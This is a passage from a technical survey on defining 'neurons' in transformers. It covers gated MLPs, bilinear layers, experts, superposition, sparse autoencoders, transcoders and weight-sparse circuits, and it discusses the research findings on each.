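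GELU units cannot be rescaled this way, because GELU(2) is about 1.95 while twice GELU(1) is about 1.68. Apart from coincidences in the weights, such as two units with identical input weights, reordering the units is the only change that leaves the layer's output the same. Gated layers also allow some rescaling. Reordering renumbers the units without mixing them, so a unit that responds to Python code is still a single unit afterwards.

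### Input and output directions

A privileged basis is not enough to make something a neuron. In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues list two other activations that have a privileged basis: attention patterns, whose axes are positions in the text, and tokens, whose axes are entries in the vocabulary. Nanda does not use the word "neuron" for either.

In Nanda's definition, a transformer neuron has a vector of input weights (its column of W_in) and a vector of output weights (its row of W_out). Both vectors have the same dimension as the residual stream, so each is a direction in it. The neuron reads from the stream along its input vector and writes to it along its output vector.

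Researchers who study convolutional networks treat the activation, a single number, as the neuron's output. Nanda instead treats a transformer neuron's output as the vector it adds to the residual stream. Two neurons with the same input weights would respond to the same text, but one might strengthen the "plural" direction while the other weakened it.

The 2021 paper reports that some MLP neurons have strongly opposed input and output directions, and suggests that they may delete information from the residual stream. Suppose such a neuron reads "plural" with strength 5, has an activation of about 5, and writes in the opposite direction with weight 1. Its output then roughly cancels the "plural" feature. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activations would call it a plural detector and miss the deletion.

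Describing a neuron by its input and output directions also doesn't depend on the residual stream's axes. If the stream rotates, both directions rotate with it, and the neuron's activation stays the same. The dot product of one neuron's output direction with the input direction of a neuron in a later layer also stays the same. Such products are among what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. Normalisation aside, they measure how strongly the first neuron directly excites or inhibits the second. For neurons in the last MLP layer, multiplying the output direction by the model's unembedding matrix shows which tokens each neuron makes more or less likely.

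*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021) describes the same two vectors as an entry in a memory, with the input direction as the key and the output direction as the value. A neuron's activation measures how well the current position matches its key, and the MLP layer adds up the values, weighted by those activations. These keys and values are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes new keys and values for every text. The paper argues that the keys respond to patterns in the text and that the values favour particular next tokens.

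In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues (2022) applied this view to factual knowledge. They looked for the hidden units in BERT whose activations contributed most to completing a factual statement correctly, and called them knowledge neurons. On this view, the model's ability to state a particular fact depends heavily on a small set of entries in the memory.

The key-value view fits the narrow definition well, because each hidden unit has exactly one key and one value, while a coordinate of the residual stream has neither.

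### Privileged but not necessarily interpretable

Even if the architecture singles out the hidden units of an MLP, they may not mean anything to a person. Nanda calls a basis interpretable if each of its directions corresponds to an interpretable feature, and he distinguishes this from being privileged. The hidden units may form a basis that is privileged but not interpretable. A basis can also be interpretable without being privileged. For example, a researcher might analyse the trained weights and find a set of directions that all make sense, but if retraining the model produced a completely different set, the architecture could not have predicted them.

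In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw good theoretical reasons to expect hidden units to be interpretable. The activation function should encourage features to align with them. An MLP layer typically has four hidden units for each dimension of the residual stream, and information can bypass the hidden layer by staying in the stream. The stream is much more crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 hidden units have written to it for each of its dimensions.

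The architectural argument had identified which axes to examine, but they found most neurons hard to explain. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

The calculations with rotations could not have ruled this out, because they prove only that GELU acts differently on the stored axes of the hidden layer than on other axes. Whether training places features along those axes is an empirical question, although the 2021 definition of a privileged basis includes the claim that the architecture encourages it. Arora and colleagues offer the privileged basis only as a hypothesis for why MLP activations gave them smaller circuits than MLP outputs.

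The issue is older than transformers. In *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models* (1986), Paul Smolensky compared two ways of describing a neural network. The neural description gives the activity of each unit, while the conceptual description gives the strength of patterns across many units, where each pattern might stand for a concept. Smolensky asked when the two descriptions are equivalent.

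In a linear network, describing activity by units is mathematically equivalent to describing it by patterns across those units. Suppose the activities x lead to new activities y = xW, and the pattern strengths are p = xR, where R is a rotation. The new pattern strengths are then yR = p(RᵀWR), which has the same form as y = xW, with RᵀWR as the weights instead of W.

With a nonlinearity f, the activities follow y = f(xW), and the new pattern strengths are yR = f(pRᵀW)R. Because the final R cannot move inside f, the exact rule is simple only when it describes units. Calculating how the patterns change requires converting them back into unit activities, applying f to each unit separately and converting the results into patterns again.

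This supports the narrow definition's choice of axes, but it does not imply that each unit represents a concept. A network can compute unit by unit while its concepts correspond to patterns across many units. Arora and colleagues cite Smolensky for the point that a network's concepts need not align with individual neurons.

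## What counts as the activation of a gated neuron

Nanda's definition gives each neuron one vector of input weights and one vector of output weights. This fits GPT-2, but most current language models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit has two vectors of input weights. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, the most common gated design. Noam Shazeer proposed SwiGLU in 2020 because it worked better in tests. He attributed its success to "divine benevolence", as *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) notes.

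The hidden units of a gated layer are as easy to count as those of GPT-2, but it is less obvious which number is a unit's activation.

### Two projections and one product

Let x be the normalised residual stream, g_i and u_i the two input vectors of hidden unit i, and d_i its output vector. The unit computes

h_i = SiLU(g_i·x)(u_i·x)

and the layer adds the sum of h_i d_i over all its units to the residual stream. SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies a number z by a fraction between 0 and 1 that rises with z. The resulting curve is much like GELU, but it dips further below zero, to about −0.28. The first projection therefore acts as a gate on the second.

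Four numbers could count as the unit's activation. The table gives them for two inputs, A and B.

| Candidate | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate before SiLU, g·x | 2 | −1 |
| Gate after SiLU | 1.76 | −0.27 |
| Ungated projection, u·x | −3 | 4 |
| Product, h | −5.3 | −1.1 |

The gate is higher for A than for B, but the ungated projection and the product are higher for B.

The narrow definition takes a neuron's activation to be its value "after the nonlinearity", which could mean either the gate after SiLU or the product. The product is the better choice because it multiplies the output vector, as a GPT-2 neuron's activation does. Arora and colleagues record the product, as do the other studies of gated neurons discussed below.

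Software can obscure the choice between these candidates. TransformerLens is an open-source library for recording activations, and its documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module* lists three of the four as `hook_pre` (the gate before SiLU), `hook_pre_linear` (the ungated projection) and `hook_post` (the product). In GPT-2, the "post" value is GELU applied to the "pre" value, but in a gated layer it also depends on the ungated projection, so someone who records only `hook_pre` cannot work out what the neuron contributed.

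The choice also affects simple statistics. Researchers often say a neuron has fired if its value after the nonlinearity is positive. For input A, the neuron has fired if they use the gate but not if they use the product, even though the neuron makes a large contribution to the residual stream.

Zero ablation gives the same result for all four candidates, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. With mean ablation, the result depends on which candidate is replaced. If A and B are the whole dataset, replacing the product with its average gives −3.2 for both inputs. Replacing the gate after SiLU with its average of 0.75 gives −2.2 for A and 3.0 for B, so the unit's output still depends on the input.

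Multiplication also complicates methods that estimate a unit's importance from gradients. If h = ab, the gradient of h with respect to a is b, so a's score (its value times its gradient) is ab. The score for b is also ab, so the two scores add up to 2ab, twice the actual product. Arora and colleagues therefore halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such values.

### Two ways to be negative

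A gated neuron's activation can be as large in the negative direction as in the positive, whereas GPT-2's neurons have almost no negative range because GELU never returns a value below about −0.17.

In the table, A's activation is negative because the gate is open and the ungated projection is negative. B's is negative because the gate is slightly below zero and the ungated projection is positive. The size of the activation doesn't always distinguish these two kinds of input. If B's ungated projection were 20 instead of 4, its activation would be −5.4, almost the same as A's.

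The small negative values of SiLU and GELU can affect a model's output, though researchers often ignore them and treat both functions as smooth versions of ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found an example in the last layer of OLMo-7B. The neuron's output vector points away from the word "again", so a negative activation makes "again" more likely. After "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is slightly negative and the ungated projection is positive. The neuron's activation is therefore negative and reinforces "again", whereas it would be zero if the gate used ReLU.

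### The sign is arbitrary

Suppose an engineer reverses both u_i and d_i. The unit's contribution to the residual stream is then

SiLU(g_i·x)(−u_i·x)(−d_i) = SiLU(g_i·x)(u_i·x)d_i

which is what it was before. The model's output stays the same for every text, but every activation of that neuron changes sign. Input A now gives 5.3 and input B gives 1.1. The engineer can do this to any selection of neurons. The gate vector has no such freedom, because SiLU(2) is 1.76 and SiLU(−2) is −0.24.

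The same argument works for any nonzero number c. Multiplying u_i by c and dividing d_i by c multiplies the activation by c and leaves the model unchanged. A rule such as "the neuron is active above 5" therefore has no fixed meaning across neurons, and a ranking of neurons by average activation partly reflects how training divided the scale between the two vectors. This rescaling does not change h_i d_i, the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream.

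Training may determine the scale. For instance, a penalty on the sum of squared weights is smallest when u_i and d_i have equal lengths. But the penalty cannot determine the sign, because reversing a vector doesn't change its length.

None of this mixes one hidden unit with another, so the layer's axes are still privileged. The architecture determines each gated neuron's axis, but not which direction along it is positive.

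This matters because the most common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts on which its activation is highest and look for what they have in common. Reversing u_i and d_i replaces those texts with the ones on which the activation used to be lowest. Gerstner and Schütze describe an OLMo-7B neuron that promotes the word "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses the word if the activation is positive. A list of the most positive examples would show only the suppression.

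In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce set out to describe every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. For each neuron they made two lists of text excerpts, one with the most positive activations and one with the most negative. A language model proposed descriptions of each list, and they kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations on other text.

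The excerpts with the most negative activations for one neuron mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while those with the most positive activations include "eastern Sierra" and "east coast". Choi and colleagues label the neuron "West/East coast". It could count as one feature, position from west to east, or as two features at opposite ends of an axis. Describing the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately turns 458,752 neurons into 917,504 units.

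Counting each neuron twice, once for each sign, probably exaggerates the number of meaningful units. In many of Gerstner and Schütze's case studies, the strongest activation of one sign was much larger than the strongest of the other, and often easier to interpret. Separate lists of top examples for each sign can also miss part of what a neuron does. Choi and colleagues note that behaviour sometimes depends on activations too moderate to appear among the top examples. Activations that come from a negative gate are usually weak, so they would rarely appear in either list.

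### Comparing what a neuron reads and writes

In their main analysis, Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons without collecting examples. They use the cosine similarities between each neuron's three weight vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They count a similarity as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

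| Projection vector u and output vector d | Gate vector g along the same line as d | Gate vector g roughly perpendicular to d |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Roughly perpendicular | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction it detects in the residual stream, and a depletion neuron weakens it. The conditional versions do so only if the gate also detects another direction. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when the residual stream also indicates that a verb comes next.

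Reversing u and d together leaves the cosine between them unchanged but flips the sign of the cosine between g and d. Because that sign is arbitrary, Gerstner and Schütze ignore it when defining their classes.

They applied the method to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons wrote along a direction that they also read, rising to about 50% in layers 7–11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, conditional enrichment neurons were the main type of such neurons in the early-middle layers, while the last few layers tended more towards depletion.

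Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero, so these proportions are far above chance. But 0.5 is a low threshold. Few neurons came close to a cosine of 1, so most of the neurons that strengthen a direction must also add something new.

In GPT-2, by contrast, Gurnee and coauthors found that neurons with opposing input and output directions are mostly in the earlier layers. Findings about where a kind of neuron occurs in GPT-2 may therefore not hold for gated models.

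For most neurons, the gate and projection vectors are nearly perpendicular, but they can still represent related things. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with the first as its gate and the second as its projection has a strongly positive activation only if both coordinates are positive. If both vectors were (1, 0), the second coordinate would not affect the activation. Gerstner and Schütze call this use of two different but related vectors double checking. Their examples include an OLMo-7B neuron that promotes "well" when both vectors respond to evidence for that word, as after "Oh".

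The classification by weights covers every neuron, but the interpretations rest on a few case studies. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers. They left the ablations that would test what each class does to future work.

### Removing the nonlinearity

A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without SiLU, so h_i = (g_i·x)(u_i·x). Swapping g_i and u_i doesn't change h_i, so neither is really the gate. Ordinary gated neurons behave similarly when g_i·x is large, because SiLU(z) is close to z for large z. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* observes that a gated neuron whose gate is open contributes a quadratic function of its input. Doubling both projections roughly quadruples its activation, whereas doubling the input to a strongly active GPT-2 neuron roughly doubles its activation.

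The hidden units of a bilinear layer have a privileged basis even without SiLU, because the layer multiplies its two projections entry by entry, and the result depends on the axes. For example, if the projections of a layer with two units are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their product is (0, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose product is (−0.5, 0.5). Reversing the rotation cannot turn this into (0, 0), because rotations preserve length. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argues that the choice of basic feature directions in a bilinear layer will always be somewhat arbitrary, because linear maps do not imply a privileged basis. That reasoning holds only for each projection on its own.

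The case for counting these units as neurons is weaker than in a SwiGLU layer, though. Suppose two units write in the same direction, the first with both input vectors along axis 1 and the second with both along axis 2. Together they contribute x₁² + x₂², the squared length of x. Two units along axes rotated by 45 degrees would contribute the same amount, so the layer's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original pair. With SiLU, the same rotation would change the contribution for x = (1, 1) from 1.46 to 1.61.

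Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, put this freedom to use. For any chosen output direction, they add up the contributions of all the hidden units to get one symmetric matrix Q, such that the layer's output in that direction is xᵀQx. They then rewrite it as

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where the v's are perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of Q, and the λ's are their weights. This is exact, and each term depends on only one direction in the input. Even here the sign of the unit is arbitrary, since replacing v with −v leaves its square unchanged.

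Pearce and colleagues tested eigenvectors as units in three bilinear language models. For output directions they used features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For most features, an approximation using only two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the true activation on inputs where the feature was active. A six-layer bilinear model performed slightly worse than a SwiGLU model trained on the same amount of data, with a loss of 1.337 compared with 1.321, and the gap almost disappeared when both had the same training time. They also gradually removed SiLU from TinyLlama-1.1B, an existing SwiGLU model, which raised its loss by about 0.05.

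Eigenvectors have their own disadvantages as replacements for neurons. Each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors, while the same hidden units are used for every output. Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, and Pearce and colleagues say they are not guaranteed to be monosemantic.

### Neurons inside experts

Many recent models replace the MLP in a block with a mixture of experts. Each expert is a small MLP, usually gated, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by a routing weight before adding it to the residual stream. The product of h and the routing weight is therefore a fifth candidate for a neuron's activation.

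Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, use h alone as the activation. They compared the neurons of experts with those of ordinary (dense) MLPs in 12 models, using 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and natural language. For each concept, they selected the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a classifier on those neurons. If one neuron is enough to classify the tokens, that neuron tracks the concept closely.

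Experts often achieved near-perfect scores with one neuron, while dense models needed more. The number of parameters doesn't seem to explain this, because OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its parameters. Models that select a smaller share of their experts also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) had found the same trend in toy models.

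The method may exaggerate the difference. Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a mixture-of-experts model many more chances to score well than a dense model with one MLP per layer. They also test each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If nine in ten of those tokens have the concept, a classifier that ignores the neuron and always answers "yes" gets an F1 score (their measure, which has a maximum of 1) of 0.95. They also select neurons by the size of a difference in activation, which depends on the arbitrary scale of u and d. The trend across models is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that most neurons in an expert are monosemantic.

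Herbst and colleagues recommend the whole expert as a more effective unit of analysis than the neuron. For instance, one expert in OLMoE-1B-7B is active inside LaTeX formatting and promotes closing brackets. The researchers do not claim, however, that experts are entirely monosemantic.

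## The case against neurons as units

The narrow definition identifies which axes to examine, but the 2021 paper that argued for it also reported that most neurons on those axes were hard to explain. Many researchers now think no definition of "neuron" would solve this, because networks represent features in a way that no set of axes can separate. On this view, finding units with one meaning each requires looking for something other than coordinates, or training a different kind of network.

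### More features than neurons

The argument comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which describes two opposing pressures on a layer. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, while superposition pushes them out of alignment. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

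A layer with n neurons has n axes, and rotating them doesn't add any. If the layer represents more than n features, some features cannot have their own axis, whichever axes a researcher picks. Choosing between MLP activations and the residual stream, or between the gate and the product in a gated layer, therefore cannot give every feature its own unit.

Elhage and colleagues also usually follow the narrow definition, reserving the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, but they expect many of those neurons in language models not to be interpretable.

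They demonstrated this in a network that receives ten features, passes them through five neurons and has to reproduce all ten:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature in x is either absent (zero) or a random number between 0 and 1. Errors on each feature after the first count three quarters as much as errors on the one before. Elhage and colleagues varied how often the features were present. At each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

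| How often each feature is present | Features represented | Neurons with a single feature |
|---|---|---|
| about 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
| about 20–50% | 6 | 3 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 |
| 5–8% | 8 | 0 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 |

When features are common, the network represents the five most important ones, each with its own neuron, and ignores the rest. In the second row, three neurons still have one feature each, while the other two share three features. One activates both neurons, another only the first, and the last only the second. Both neurons are polysemantic, but someone looking at the pair could usually tell which feature was present. In the bottom row, every feature activates a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

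This network only stores features, but networks can also compute in superposition. In another experiment, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. An exact calculation needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features without superposition. When each feature was present 0.1% of the time, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic.

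Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less certain how far these results apply to real language models. Their main evidence that the results carry over is that real networks, like the toy ones, often contain both clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. They also point out that language models contain information about people of modest fame, including several of the paper's authors. Such people presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens, and features that rare would seldom interfere with one another.

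The argument also depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues mostly define a feature as something a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to, a definition Olah also considered. Their ideal units are therefore still neurons, but in an imagined larger network that the real one approximates.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to attention heads and layers. Attention heads are also polysemantic, and single layers seem too coarse, partly because some representations may span several of them. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components such as neurons, heads or layers. They don't name a settled replacement, and they say current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations. Nanda, who uses "neuron" in the narrow sense, is a coauthor,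 so using the word that way does not commit a researcher to neurons as the best units.

### Learning the units

If the features are directions that outnumber the axes, researchers can try to find those directions from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. Let x be an activation vector from one place in the language model. In the basic version, the SAE computes

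f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, turns x into a longer list f, whose entries researchers call latents. The second step, the decoder, adds up one learned direction for each latent, scaled by that latent's activation. Researchers record x at many millions of tokens and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

while leaving the language model unchanged. The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs x. The second adds up the latents' activations, so it favours explanations that use few latents, and λ sets the balance. Training has to hold the length of the decoder directions fixed, because otherwise doubling every direction and halving every activation would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input.

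Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of the three features that shared a plane at angles of 120 degrees. If only the first feature is present, the interference on the other two latents is negative and ReLU removes it, so the reconstruction is exact. If the first two are both present, their latents activate at 0.5 instead of 1, and the reconstruction has half the correct length. An SAE therefore relies on features being rare, as superposition does.

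An SAE latent has almost everything that Nanda's definition requires of a neuron. It has a vector of input weights, a vector of output weights and an elementwise nonlinearity between them. However, it is a hidden unit in an auxiliary network that isn't part of the language model. Its activation, like an MLP neuron's, doesn't depend on the axes used to describe the residual stream.

SAEs describe what an activation contains, but not how an MLP layer computed it. A latent's direction is usually a combination of very many neurons, so tracing one latent back to another through an MLP means following all of their nonlinearities. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by imitating the whole layer. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but x is now the input to the MLP, and the training target is the MLP output:

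L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z its list of hidden activations. The result is a much wider MLP in which few units are active at once, and researchers can substitute it for the original.

This makes connections between layers easier to describe. A unit's direct contribution to a unit in a later transcoder is its activation, which varies with the text, times a fixed virtual weight between the two. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to rank GPT-2's vocabulary by how strongly each token's embedding would activate one unit in the first layer. The top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could infer without looking at any text that the unit probably detects Eastern European surnames.

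Training a transcoder to predict the MLP's output, rather than to reconstruct its own input as an SAE does, doesn't seem to make its units harder to understand. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, researchers found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder units and 38 of 50 SAE latents. But a transcoder could match the MLP's output closely while computing it differently.

### Objections to learned units

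Unlike a layer's neurons, which describe its activations exactly, an SAE always leaves something out. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of different sizes on the residual stream in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The table shows four of them. The last column gives the share of the model's performance that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. Replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%, and leaving it unchanged scores 100%.

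| Latents in the SAE | Average number active | Squared error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last doubling in size achieved very little. Recovering 98% of the gap between zeroing the residual stream and running the original model is also less impressive than it looks, because zeroing is so destructive that the remaining 2% could still be a noticeable loss. A common remedy is to add the reconstruction error back as a separate term. The model then behaves exactly as before, but the extra term has no interpretation.

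Another problem is that the units depend on the size of the SAE. In feature splitting, one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For instance, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, may split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". They don't think this splitting is necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail might be useful.

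Chanin and colleagues are more worried about what they call absorption. In an SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B, one latent appeared to mean "starts with S". It activated on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. Ablating the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from it. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the information about the word's first letter.

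The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, and the token "short" has strength 1 along both. Two latents, each with activation 1, would have a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent can then stay off for this token.

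Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with just four features in a 50-dimensional space, so it doesn't require superposition. The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it. They suggest penalties designed for hierarchies of features might help, but they didn't test any.

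Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs could find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of units that can't be broken down further. They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, it supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented much the same information, which the reconstruction then included twice.

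Trying every combination of latents would have taken too long, so the similarity of decoder directions served as a guide. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-latent version, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents of this kind to the smaller SAE tended to improve it, which suggests that it was missing some features entirely, as well as combining others.

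A second SAE, called a meta-SAE, was trained on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents to test whether those latents can be broken down further. It represented each direction as a combination of about four out of 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents including those for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

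The sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations of features in larger SAEs. A small SAE might represent coloured shapes with three latents for colours and three for shapes, so that a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination and activate only one at a time, which lowers the penalty without adding any information.

The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large SAEs' latents are composites. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The experiments also covered just two language models and no very large SAEs. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing the SAE size that works best for the task.

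That is a reasonable way to use a tool, but it weakens the case for latents as the natural replacement for neurons. Neuron counts for GPT-2 small differ by a factor of almost four between the broad and narrow definitions. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on a single layer differ in size by a factor of 128, and nothing in the model determines which size is right.

### Training coordinates to be usable

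The alternative is to change how the model is trained, so that its own coordinates are easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues note that penalizing hidden activations is enough to remove superposition from their toy networks, though it increases the error. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and coauthors tried a related idea on language models, using an activation function that multiplies each hidden value by its softmax weight. Units that are active together therefore weaken one another. Hidden values of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, while three values of 4 become about 1.3 each. The function thus discourages a layer from spreading a feature over many units.

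In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A hidden unit in one of these models reads from only a few coordinates of the residual stream, compared with all 768 in GPT-2 small.

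Gao and colleagues call the units of their circuits nodes, and they count four kinds:

- an MLP neuron, read after GELU;
- an attention channel, which is one coordinate of a query, key or value;
- a residual channel read, which is one coordinate of the normalised residual stream as a layer receives it;
- a residual channel write, which is one coordinate of the vector that a layer adds to the stream.

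An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

Gao and colleagues use "neuron" in the narrow sense, but their list of nodes is close to the broad definition. The usual objection to counting residual coordinates, that they are arbitrary, has much less force here than in an ordinary transformer, because training and architecture together single them out. Rotating the residual stream would replace many of the models' zero weights with nonzero ones, just as rotating a weight vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The models also keep only the largest quarter or so of the activations at each kind of node, and which activations are largest depends on the axes.

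To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a number for every node that determined whether to keep it. They fixed the activations of deleted nodes at their averages over the training data. They minimised the error on the task plus a penalty for every node kept. Because switching a node on or off abruptly provides no useful gradient, they used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They then searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%.

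The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with similar overall performance. Part of this difference may follow directly from the sparsity, because size is measured mainly in edges. In a dense model, ten neurons that each connect to ten channels have 100 edges, however simple their function.

The individual circuits are more persuasive. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer produce two residual channels, one positive on any opening quotation mark and one positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. Deleting only such circuits from the model severely harmed performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

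Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors, and it did, even in the complete model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

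Sparse weights did not remove polysemanticity completely. Some nodes in the string circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things. Gao and colleagues also caution that replacing nodes with their average values is a weaker test than replacing them with values from random inputs, and their circuits did much worse on the stronger test.

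An interpretable model trained from scratch doesn't directly explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their residual streams. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the coordinates of the sparse model. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use a single mark instead of a double one. A test on a second task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that the two kinds of model can represent some features in corresponding ways.

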